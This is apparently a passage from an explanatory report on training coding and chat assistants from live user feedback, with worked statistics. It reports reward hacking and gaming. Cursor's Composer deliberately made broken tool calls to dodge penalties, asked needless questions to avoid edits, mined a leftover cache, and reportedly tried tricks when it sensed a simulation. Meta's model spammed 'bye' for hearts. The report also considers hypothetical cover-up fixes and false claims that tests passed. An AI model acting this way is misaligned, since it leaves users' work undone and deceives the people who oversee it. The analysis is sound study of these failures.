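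Individual reactions are very noisy. Distinguishing a 27% acceptance rate from the 25% threshold with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 displays. No exact piece of code comes up 2,000 times, but the same weights handle millions of similar situations, so the updates from all of them add up.

Each step needs fresh data because the formula averages over the current model's outputs. Suppose programmers nearly always reject a certain suggestion, and one update cuts how often the model shows it from 50% of cases to 10%. The suggestion still makes up half of the old log, so training on that log again would push its probability down five times as hard as training on fresh data would. Cursor deploys the new checkpoint to users and collects new data rather than correcting the old data with importance weights.

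The reward for showing nothing is always zero, so a model that stops making suggestions in some kind of code gets no more evidence about whether users would accept them. The unseen phone review in the news example has the same problem. Cursor's report doesn't say whether the company does anything to explore beyond the usual random sampling of outputs.

### A filter outside the model

GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant, once used a separate filter to limit unwanted suggestions. *copilot internals*, an outside analysis of the extension's code, found that this small filter runs on the programmer's computer before any request goes out. It appears to be a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The 11 inputs include the programming language, whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character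 before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raises the score, while a closing one lowers it, presumably because the expression is already complete. If the score is below 0.15, the extension doesn't call the model.

A filter like this takes little compute, and changing the threshold takes one line of code, but it has to run before the suggestion exists. Mozannar and colleagues measured how much that matters, using about 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They tested how often a predictor ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one. A predictor without access to the suggestions did so 63% of the time, and one with access did so 80% of the time.

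The researchers proposed using both predictors in sequence and tested the idea on past records. At one setting that ignored computing costs, the second predictor hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The paper calculates that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, and warns that this is probably an overestimate. The figure is too high because of an arithmetic error. Programmers had accepted the other 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which make up 4.6% of all suggestions, but the paper subtracts them as if they were 4.6% of the accepted ones. The filter would actually have hidden a fifth of the accepted suggestions. That leaves 17.9 acceptances for every 47.1 suggestions shown, a rate of 38%, which is still more than two-thirds higher than the original rate.

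In Tab, "no suggestion" is one of the model's possible outputs, so the same training teaches it both when to make a suggestion and what to write. The decision can use everything the model computes about the code, instead of 11 clues. However, the full model must run even when it shows nothing, and changing the threshold requires more training.

### What the headline result amounts to

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, which is the usual meaning, the number of accepted suggestions rises by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the gain is in fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 on the same traffic and programmers would accept 32% of them, or 253. Rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to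 537. If the 28% meant percentage points, accepted suggestions in this example would rise by two-thirds.

The old model with a perfect filter would have produced almost the same figures. Hiding 210 of 1,000 suggestions, all of which programmers were going to reject, leaves 250 acceptances out of 790, an accept rate 27% higher. But real filters also hide some good suggestions. When Mozannar and colleagues hid a quarter of Copilot's suggestions, programmers had accepted about one in 19 of the hidden ones. So the new Tab model probably dropped some good suggestions and made up for them by writing better ones elsewhere.

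Cursor did not publish the accept rates themselves, the length of the accepted suggestions, how much of the accepted code programmers kept, or the margin of error. It also published no comparison with a model trained in one batch on the same feedback, so readers cannot judge whether the two-hour loop was worth building.

GitHub's A/B tests of Copilot's "next edit suggestions" model are the nearest substitute. The model proposes changes near the cursor as well as new code, and GitHub published test results for three releases in 2025. The last column below multiplies the first two changes, treating both as relative.

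| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's May and November results were very similar to Cursor's, and GitHub got them with ordinary batch releases rather than a live training loop. The products and starting points differ, so the table doesn't show which method is better. The stronger argument for the live loop may be speed. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025, and none was good enough to replace the May release.

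### The trouble with accept rate

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible accept rate but later reconsidered. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this focus could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

The simple form of the threshold reward has the same flaw. Suppose a model can write five lines, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if all of it is right. When $t = 0.25$, the five-line block has a 44% chance of acceptance and earns 0.19 on average, while a single line earns 0.60 on average. Offering the five lines one at a time earns 3.0 in total, about 15 times as much as the block, even though the programmer gets the same code and has to stop and check it five times.

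Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in real data. They trained a model on Copilot's records to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each off at every possible point, and checked which version the model scored highest. When the programmer had already written at least a line of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems, and it was a single token for at least 40. Part of the bias may come from Copilot itself, since the model was trained only on the kinds of suggestion that Copilot makes.

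Accept rate also rises if a developer shows only the suggestions the model is surest of, as Cognition, which owns the Windsurf editor, points out in *Windsurf Tab v2*. At the extreme, the tool would rarely suggest anything, and then only obvious code. Cognition held the frequency of predictions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code the model helps to write. It reports 54% more characters per prediction on average, with the accept rate unchanged. Cursor's headline result, fewer suggestions and a higher accept rate, is the pattern Cognition warns about. However, the number of accepted suggestions held steady, and it would have fallen if the model had only become more reluctant to suggest code. Programmers could still be getting less code than before if the accepted suggestions also became shorter, and the published figures don't rule that out.

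GitHub responded by adding a measure of how many accepted characters remain in the file some time later. Rewards for length can instead make completions too long. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions, and the model padded them with comments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar problem with a later bonus for responses that contained several edits, after which models added trivial comments as extra edits. Microsoft's engineers compared nine candidate models trained with the bonus and nine without. With the bonus, the typical number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41, but the share of suggestions that a language-model judge expected programmers to accept fell from 34.4% to 30.7%, so the engineers dropped it.

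A rejection doesn't always mean that the suggestion was bad, because the programmer may be thinking or reading documentation. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%, but a live product has no such labels. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, add that a rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding someone of a function's name when the arguments are wrong. When they trained their own filter, they counted any suggestion that a programmer had requested with a keystroke as wanted, even if the programmer then rejected it.

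The editor's design also affects whether users accept or reject suggestions. Copilot used to show some ignored suggestions again in a different form. When Microsoft stopped this, dismissals per user fell by 22%, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. A system training on dismissals would have penalized the model for those repeats.

Programmers also disagree about how much help they want. Cognition found that some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model too timid, so it added a setting. GitHub added one too in October 2026. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes a single model that reads a tag for low or high eagerness and changes how often it suggests edits and how large they are. In terms of the threshold reward, these programmers want different values of $t$, and a model trained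 on everyone's reactions with one $t$ learns a compromise between them.

### How other companies train on the same signals

Copilot's current training involves users only indirectly. The 2026 Copilot report describes a method in which the model writes eight responses to a recorded coding situation, and a second language model and a set of fixed rules then score each response 1 or 0. The update is the policy gradient, except that it subtracts a baseline computed from the eight scores. If three of the eight pass and the baseline is the average score, a pass counts as +0.625 and a failure as −0.375. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise, because responses no longer score well just because the situation was easy.

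A live product can't compare users' reactions to several responses to the same request, because the programmer sees only one suggestion at a time and the same situation doesn't recur. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method, which ran into the same limit and used an algorithm that works with one response per request. A grader can compare eight answers to the same question, but its scores only estimate what users want. Users' reactions show this more directly, but with more noise.

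Copilot's users influence the grader through their recorded acceptances and dismissals. An automated agent compared these with the grader's verdicts and rewrote the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to reduce the disagreements. At the end, A/B tests with users, lasting 5 to 14 days, are used to decide whether a candidate is fit for release. In one round, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but staff who tried them found code inserted in the wrong place, duplicated code and too many suggestions. Finding such faults requires people and takes days, which is hard to fit into a loop that releases a new checkpoint every two hours.

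Cognition describes a similar process for Windsurf Tab, in which the team ran reinforcement learning, examined the failures, rewrote the reward and tried again. When a programmer had just typed `def`, the Python keyword that begins a function, one early model tried to make the file runnable again. This behavior is useful in most coding models but annoying in autocomplete. Cognition then confirmed the improvement in A/B tests. It does not describe a loop that delivers new weights to users within hours.

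Augment, another coding-assistant company, used data more like Cursor's. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how the company recorded the state of the editor and the sequence of text changes as developers worked, trained a reward model on these records, and then used it to train the completion model. The data came from Augment's own staff and from users who had opted in. This was batch feedback training rather than live learning, because Augment did not collect a fresh round of user reactions for each update. Augment says that, on an internal benchmark, the method helped as much as doubling the model's size. The article also equates the gain with ten times more fine-tuning data, but the caption to its chart gives the figure as twice as much.

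Tencent trains a completion model on what programmers wrote instead of its suggestions, which accept-or-reject rewards ignore. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer has moved on, the system takes the code that is now between those two points. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the completion model is trained to produce it. This gives the model the right code, whereas a rejection only indicates that its suggestion was wrong. The method uses no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning, and the main training set was a fixed collection of 50,000 examples.

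Over five months of improvements to this system, the accept rate among Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This is a larger relative gain than Cursor's, but it compares different months instead of randomly assigned users. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which is another reason not to treat accept rate as a measure of usefulness. The team also had to train the model when to suggest nothing, and found that about one empty example for every ten others worked best. With too many, the model tended not to suggest anything.

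### Why completion suits live learning

Cursor stands out first for its scale. Tencent's product had over 10,000 daily users who made about 273 requests each, or 2.7 million a day. On Cursor's schedule, that would give about 230,000 requests per two-hour step, less than 1% of what Cursor has. RLinf had the algorithm and the software but no large user base, so it used a language model as the judge. Its small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model from the same family with 21 times as many parameters. But the same judge supplied the rewards and scored the test, so the result shows that the training can raise the judge's scores, not whether it can produce suggestions that programmers like.

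All of Cursor's requests also involve the same task, which is to predict the next edit to the given code. What the model learns from one programmer's rejection therefore applies to many other programmers the same afternoon. A chat assistant with equal traffic would get less feedback on each kind of task, because its requests would range over recipes, legal questions and poems.

Programmers accept or reject each short suggestion quickly. RLinf's modified editor recorded a rejection if the programmer didn't press Tab within 10 seconds, and a similar rule would let Cursor finish collecting data soon after releasing a checkpoint. Quick feedback on each suggestion also makes completion close to a contextual bandit problem. Suggestions aren't fully independent, since accepting one line changes what the next should be, but the programmer's overall aim seldom depends on a single suggestion. By contrast,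 Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can take a long series of actions on one request before anyone can judge the result.

Finally, most errors do little harm. Editors don't approve Tab's suggestions as they do MSN's stories, but each suggestion remains grey text until the programmer accepts it, and a bad one disappears at the next keystroke. Cursor can therefore let the public try a checkpoint that is barely an hour old. The exception is a mistake that the programmer doesn't notice. De Moor and colleagues cite studies finding that the bugs introduced by AI completions are often subtle. An accepted line with a subtle bug gets the same 0.75 reward as a correct one, and the bug may not show up until the model has been updated dozens more times.

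## Cursor Composer: extending live learning to a coding agent

Composer carries out whole programming tasks. A programmer might type "discounted invoices come out wrong, fix it", and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and reports back. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions much as it trains Tab, but each reaction comes later and covers many more decisions, and the user contributes to the work being judged.

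### From one suggestion to hundreds of actions

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the agent's work as a series of actions. Each action calls one or more tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and gets a result back. The probability of action $a_t$ depends on the request $x$, the earlier actions and their results $y$:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, y_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

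If the agent misreads the request and opens the wrong file, the mistake makes every later step worse, so the contextual bandit model no longer fits. Feedback is also slower. A programmer accepts or rejects a Tab suggestion in seconds, while Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

That feedback often applies to the session as a whole. If the session earns a reward $R$, the basic policy gradient multiplies every action by the same number:

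$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_1,y_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},y_{t-1})$$

When a session of 100 actions succeeds despite one bad one, training makes the bad action more likely along with the other 99. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment. Training can still discourage the bad action, because that action turns up more often in failed sessions, but this may take a lot of data. Suppose sessions succeed 80% of the time without a certain mistake and 70% with it. Telling those rates apart reliably takes about 300 sessions of each kind. If the mistake lowers the success rate only to 79%, telling them apart takes about 26,000 of each.

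Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives an example of a mistake that barely affects the outcome. The model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. To correct this, the engineers insert a hint listing the available tools at that point in the record and compute how it changes the model's probabilities for its next action. They then train the model to give the changed probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Cursor used this method in the main training run for Composer 2.5 and doesn't say whether the live loop uses it too.

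### Simulating the computer and simulating the user

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated environments. Each practice task runs on its own virtual machine, which holds a copy of a codebase and gives the model the tools it would have in Cursor. This works well because software can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the programmer is much harder to reproduce. In a real session, some of what the agent observes comes from a person who makes vague requests, interrupts, changes their mind and decides when the job is finished. A second model could simulate that person, but its mistakes would become part of the training. Live sessions avoid this problem because they use real people.

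Simulated computers aren't perfect either. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says that the model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. If so, its scores in simulation are a poor guide to how it behaves for users. Cassano doesn't say how often this happens or how Cursor established it.

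A model can also exploit a simulation without recognising it as one. In some of Composer 2.5's practice tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. Once, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a type checker's leftover cache file. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. These shortcuts show that the tasks had flaws, but a programmer working on a real task might look in the same places.

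Simulation has a large statistical advantage, though, because it can compare several attempts at the same task, as Copilot's training does. In the interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during training, mentions 16 or 128 attempts, against one for a live request. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. Without such comparisons or a good estimate of each request's difficulty, a live learner needs about 2.8 times as many sessions to measure success with the same precision.

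Live training also can't start from a weak model, because people would stop using it and the feedback would end. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation before the live stage, which Dzhulgakov calls a cherry on top.

### The five-hour cycle

In the live loop that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' behaviour into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and, if it finds no significant decline, releases it through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The whole process takes about five hours.

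Cursor hasn't published the reward formula. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. For the other measure, a language model judges from the user's replies whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests satisfaction, while pasting in an error message suggests a problem. The live rewards may well resemble these measures, since the published results for Composer 1.5 also cover edits that remain in the codebase and replies that express dissatisfaction.

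Billions of tokens contain relatively few outcomes. If a session averages 50,000 tokens, five billion tokens make up only 100,000 sessions, compared with the tens of millions of requests available for each Tab step.

The outcomes are also noisy. A user may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code because they haven't read it. Averaging over $n$ sessions reduces random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If about half of sessions succeed, the success rate measured over 100 sessions is typically off by 5 percentage points, enough to hide a real gain of one point. Over 10,000 sessions the typical error is half a point. An update based on a small batch would mostly reflect chance, so Cursor needs large batches. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as users regularly keeping code with a hidden flaw.

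Collecting these batches is slow. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the live loop takes very large steps using only on-policy data, which leaves processors idle for long periods. In simulation, practice sessions and training run at the same time, and training can use slightly old data. Dzhulgakov says a training step in simulation takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 steps fit into the five hours the live loop needs to produce one new version.

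Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, and a full copy takes up about a terabyte. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each training step changes the weights so little that the compressed difference is only a few gigabytes. ByteDance's approach of sending only the changes therefore works for a large language model too, even when training can adjust any of its weights. Cassano says the live loop uses the same system to deliver new weights.

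Longer tasks will make it harder to keep the cycle short. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges finished work. Cassano said the team was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would later have to lengthen it again to cover longer tasks.

### CursorBench as a release gate

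CursorBench is the main named test a new checkpoint must pass. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor built it after public benchmark scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. One task consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix".

The tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In the version used for Composer 2, the typical reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The requests are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to explain why a program reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The server logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a build tool.

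The benchmark clearly separates Composer's main versions, with scores of 38.0% for Composer 1, 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. Two checkpoints released five hours apart should differ much less. If a benchmark had 500 tasks and a model tried each once, a score near 60% would have a typical error of about two percentage points. Cursor averages several runs, which reduces the part of this error that comes from the model's randomness. A release gate based on this benchmark can stop a broken checkpoint, but it can easily miss a slight decline, and slight declines can add up over many releases.

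CursorBench also leaves out most of what users do, and that behavior was the reason for training on live sessions. Cursor has smaller tests that cover some of it, including how a model handles ambiguous requests, whether it leaves the code alone when someone only asks a question, and how it responds to interruptions. Jackson and colleagues say new checkpoints go through several sets of tests, but name only CursorBench.

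Training data can also overlap with the gate's test material. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) discloses that an old copy of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in that model's training data, which gave it an advantage on CursorBench. Live learning could create a similar overlap, because the engineers whose sessions supply the test tasks are also Cursor users. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they exclude those sessions from training.

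### The Composer 1.5 results

Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and they were measured on real users. But Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or test lengths. It also doesn't say how many updates separated the two versions, how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

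Detecting an effect this small takes a large sample. If 10% of sessions with the old version led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.69%. A test would need about 140,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor probably has enough traffic for that, so the result could be reliable, but readers can't verify it.

The rise in lasting edits could also come from the agent attempting less. Suppose users keep 80 of every 100 edits. If the agent stops making the six riskiest, half of which users would have kept, they keep 77 out of 94. That is 81.9%, a relative rise of 2.4%, although no edit has improved. Waiting times might also fall, since the agent does less work. Accept rate in code completion has the same weakness. Publishing the number of edits per request, or the share of requests completed, would help rule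 out this explanation.

Cursor published no safety results from these tests. An agent that runs commands can delete files, expose passwords or add a security hole, and none of the three measures would reliably detect such incidents. Counting them separately would be more informative, though serious ones may be too rare to show up in a short A/B test.

### How broken tool calls avoided a penalty

Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the software can't execute. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no negative reward.

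Suppose success earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call removes the session from the data, so it has no effect on the weights. As failed attempts make honest work less likely on such tasks, other behavior becomes more likely, including broken calls, which training never discourages. This can happen without the model having anything like an intention to cheat.

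The problem can spread to easier tasks if training subtracts the average reward as a baseline. If three equally common kinds of task have success rates of 90%, 60% and 20%, their average rewards are +0.8, +0.2 and −0.6, and the overall average is +0.13. Only the hardest tasks score below that, so training favors broken calls only on those tasks. Once they have dropped out of the data, the average rises to +0.5. Tasks with a 60% success rate are now below average, so training favors broken calls on them too. The recorded success rate climbs from 57% to 75% and then to 90%, while users get less done. Cursor doesn't say whether its live training subtracts an average or how far the problem spread.

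Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, a real attempt that gets −0.6 is the better option.

### How asking questions replaced editing

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues found that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply.

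The table shows the average reward for editing under two possible rules. Asking a question earns 0 under both.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Kept edit +1, reverted edit −1 | Kept edit 0, reverted edit −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The first rule is Tab's threshold reward with the threshold at 50% and every score doubled, so asking has a higher expected score than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success. Holding back is right for Tab, because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for a piece of work, and an unnecessary question leaves it undone and wastes their time.

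Under that rule, the model would still edit whenever it was fairly confident. Jackson and colleagues say the actual incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward that they don't describe. The second rule would have this effect because an edit can only lose points, so asking is always better unless the edit is certain to stay.

The model should still be able to ask questions, because some requests are ambiguous. A better reward would subtract a penalty for the interruption and credit the question for the edit that follows. Suppose a successful edit scores 1, a failed edit scores −1, and the penalty for asking is 0.3. On an ambiguous request, editing at once has a 40% chance of success, for an expected reward of −0.2. If the user's answer raises that chance to 90%, asking first has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. On a clear request, where the chance is already 90%, asking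 first lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.5. With this reward, the model would learn to ask only when the answer is useful. The training system would have to link the question to an edit made after the user's next message, which is another credit assignment problem. Cursor says only that it changed the reward function and that this stabilised the editing rate.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

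Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit flaws at any step from data collection to the final score. But they argue that it is also easier to catch, because each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and react when they don't get it.

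This argument is convincing for failures that users can see. If the agent says it has fixed a crash and the program crashes again, the user will probably paste in the new error. A simulated task with a weak test might keep rewarding the same false fix.

Composer's own history supports the argument less well. A user could see that a broken tool call had left the job undone, but Cursor's software discarded the record of it. Engineers noticed the excess questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, which they also do in simulation. There they found Composer 2 writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or ignoring every tool except the terminal. Automated monitoring also caught Composer 2.5 using the leftover cache. Developers can catch hacks in both live use and simulation if they monitor more than the reward.

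Hidden defects are harder to catch, as they are in code completion. Suppose one way of fixing a crash deals with the cause and works 70% of the time, while another hides the error message and appears to work 95% of the time. If apparent success earns +1 and failure earns −1, the real fix averages 0.4 and the cover-up 0.9. Training rewards the cover-up, and the user may discover only weeks later that the program has been losing data. Counting edits that survive for a month would catch more of these cases, but the data would come from a model many versions old.

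Errors that please the user can also earn a good score. If a user believes a false message from the agent that all the tests passed, they will move on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as strong evidence of success. A user who gives up and closes the editor may not send a complaint. To find such failures, Cursor would need checks that don't depend on the user's impression, such as running hidden tests or having experts review a random sample of finished sessions.

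### Has the live loop continued?

In spring 2026, a few weeks after Composer 2's release, Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was still training on live users as well as in simulation, and was shipping a new version every few hours. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, from March, describes only reinforcement learning in simulation.

Later accounts of training don't mention the loop. Cursor's description of Composer 2.5 covers simulated tasks and textual hints. Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' sessions with agents, but training on past records isn't live learning. Cursor's August post *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes further training on model-generated examples and agent tasks. SpaceXAI's September post *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards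 problems that take many hours.

This silence is weak evidence that Cursor stopped, since the Composer 2 report didn't mention the loop either, even though it was running at the time. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so it still had a model suited to live updates. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build on November 30, 2026. Cursor hasn't said publicly whether the product's agent still learns from its users every few hours.

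## Chat assistants trained on ratings and reactions

A thumbs-up on a chat reply is a weaker guide to quality than a programmer's decision to accept a line of code. Code has to run, so a bad line often causes errors within minutes. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can't test the answer right away. Their thumbs-up may mean that the advice was good, or only that the reply was kind or agreed with what they had already decided. Most people never rate anything, and a missing rating doesn't mean the reply was bad.

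In the main chat cases, developers trained the model on batches of collected user feedback. These cases are still useful evidence about live learning, because faster updates based on the same reactions would push the model in the same direction and leave less time to notice how it was changing.

### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI assistant on heart reactions. Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a reply, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly correlated with users returning. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The relationship may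 not be causal, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Meta trained a reward model on one million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts. Users heart 0.1% of messages, so it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. The reward model reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the chance that the latest reply gets a heart. In new conversations, it ranked a hearted reply above an unhearted one about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the correlation between its average score and the change in hearts in live A/B tests was 0.95.

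The reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people seldom heart any refusal. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward based on paid annotators' preferences, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

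| Measure | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of about 4% and 16%, but the scale has no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. Meta trained the helpfulness model so that if one answer scores $d$ higher than another, annotators should prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the published scores keep that scale, annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to one from the moderate version about 52% of the time, and to one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time.

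The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People often heart the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The model learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant chat first. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with repeated goodbyes. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it didn't repeat itself, but that version already showed more than half of the rise in "bye".

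Yet the goodbyes account for very little of the 28% rise in hearts. If each extra "bye" reply gets twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Engineers can count goodbyes, but it is much harder to judge whether a warmer reply to someone with a relationship problem is better or only more pleasant.

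### How much traffic a rare signal needs

With hearts this rare, even a million prompts give an imprecise result. If a fraction $p_c$ of replies from the old version and $p_t$ from the new one get hearts, and each version answers $N$ prompts, Han and colleagues give the standard error of the difference as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts per version produce 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. The standard error of the difference is 46 hearts, so the 95% margin on the 97 extra hearts is about 90 either way. The true rise could be from under 1% to 19%. For the aggressive version, the range is 19% to 37%.

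Even these margins are probably too narrow. The formula treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned each user to one version, and some people give many hearts. If hearts always came in pairs from the same person, the margin on the moderate version's result would grow from 90 to about 127, and the result would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

The table below uses the same formula to estimate how many observations each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise. The last column shows the equivalent for code suggestions with a 25% accept rate.

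| Relative rise | Replies needed, with hearts on 0.1% | Suggestions needed, with 25% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 230,000 | 650 |
| 9.7% | 1.7 million | 5,200 |
| 3% | 18 million | 53,000 |

Training has the same problem, because an update based on a million chat messages would have about 1,000 hearts to learn from, spread over every subject people discuss. A reward model helps by generalising from those hearts to score every reply, but the assistant then also learns the reward model's mistakes.

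Another possible obstacle, which turned out to be minor, is that live users rate one answer at a time, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons of two answers to the same question. Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. However, the test did not include the bias in which users choose to react, because paid annotators had judged every pair.

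### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used signals far more common than hearts. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model trained on past conversations picked the one to show. The chatbot's weights stayed fixed, so this isn't reinforcement learning of the chatbot, but it shows how the choice of signal affects which replies are picked.

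The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third to predict both together. They tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

| Signal predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
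|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

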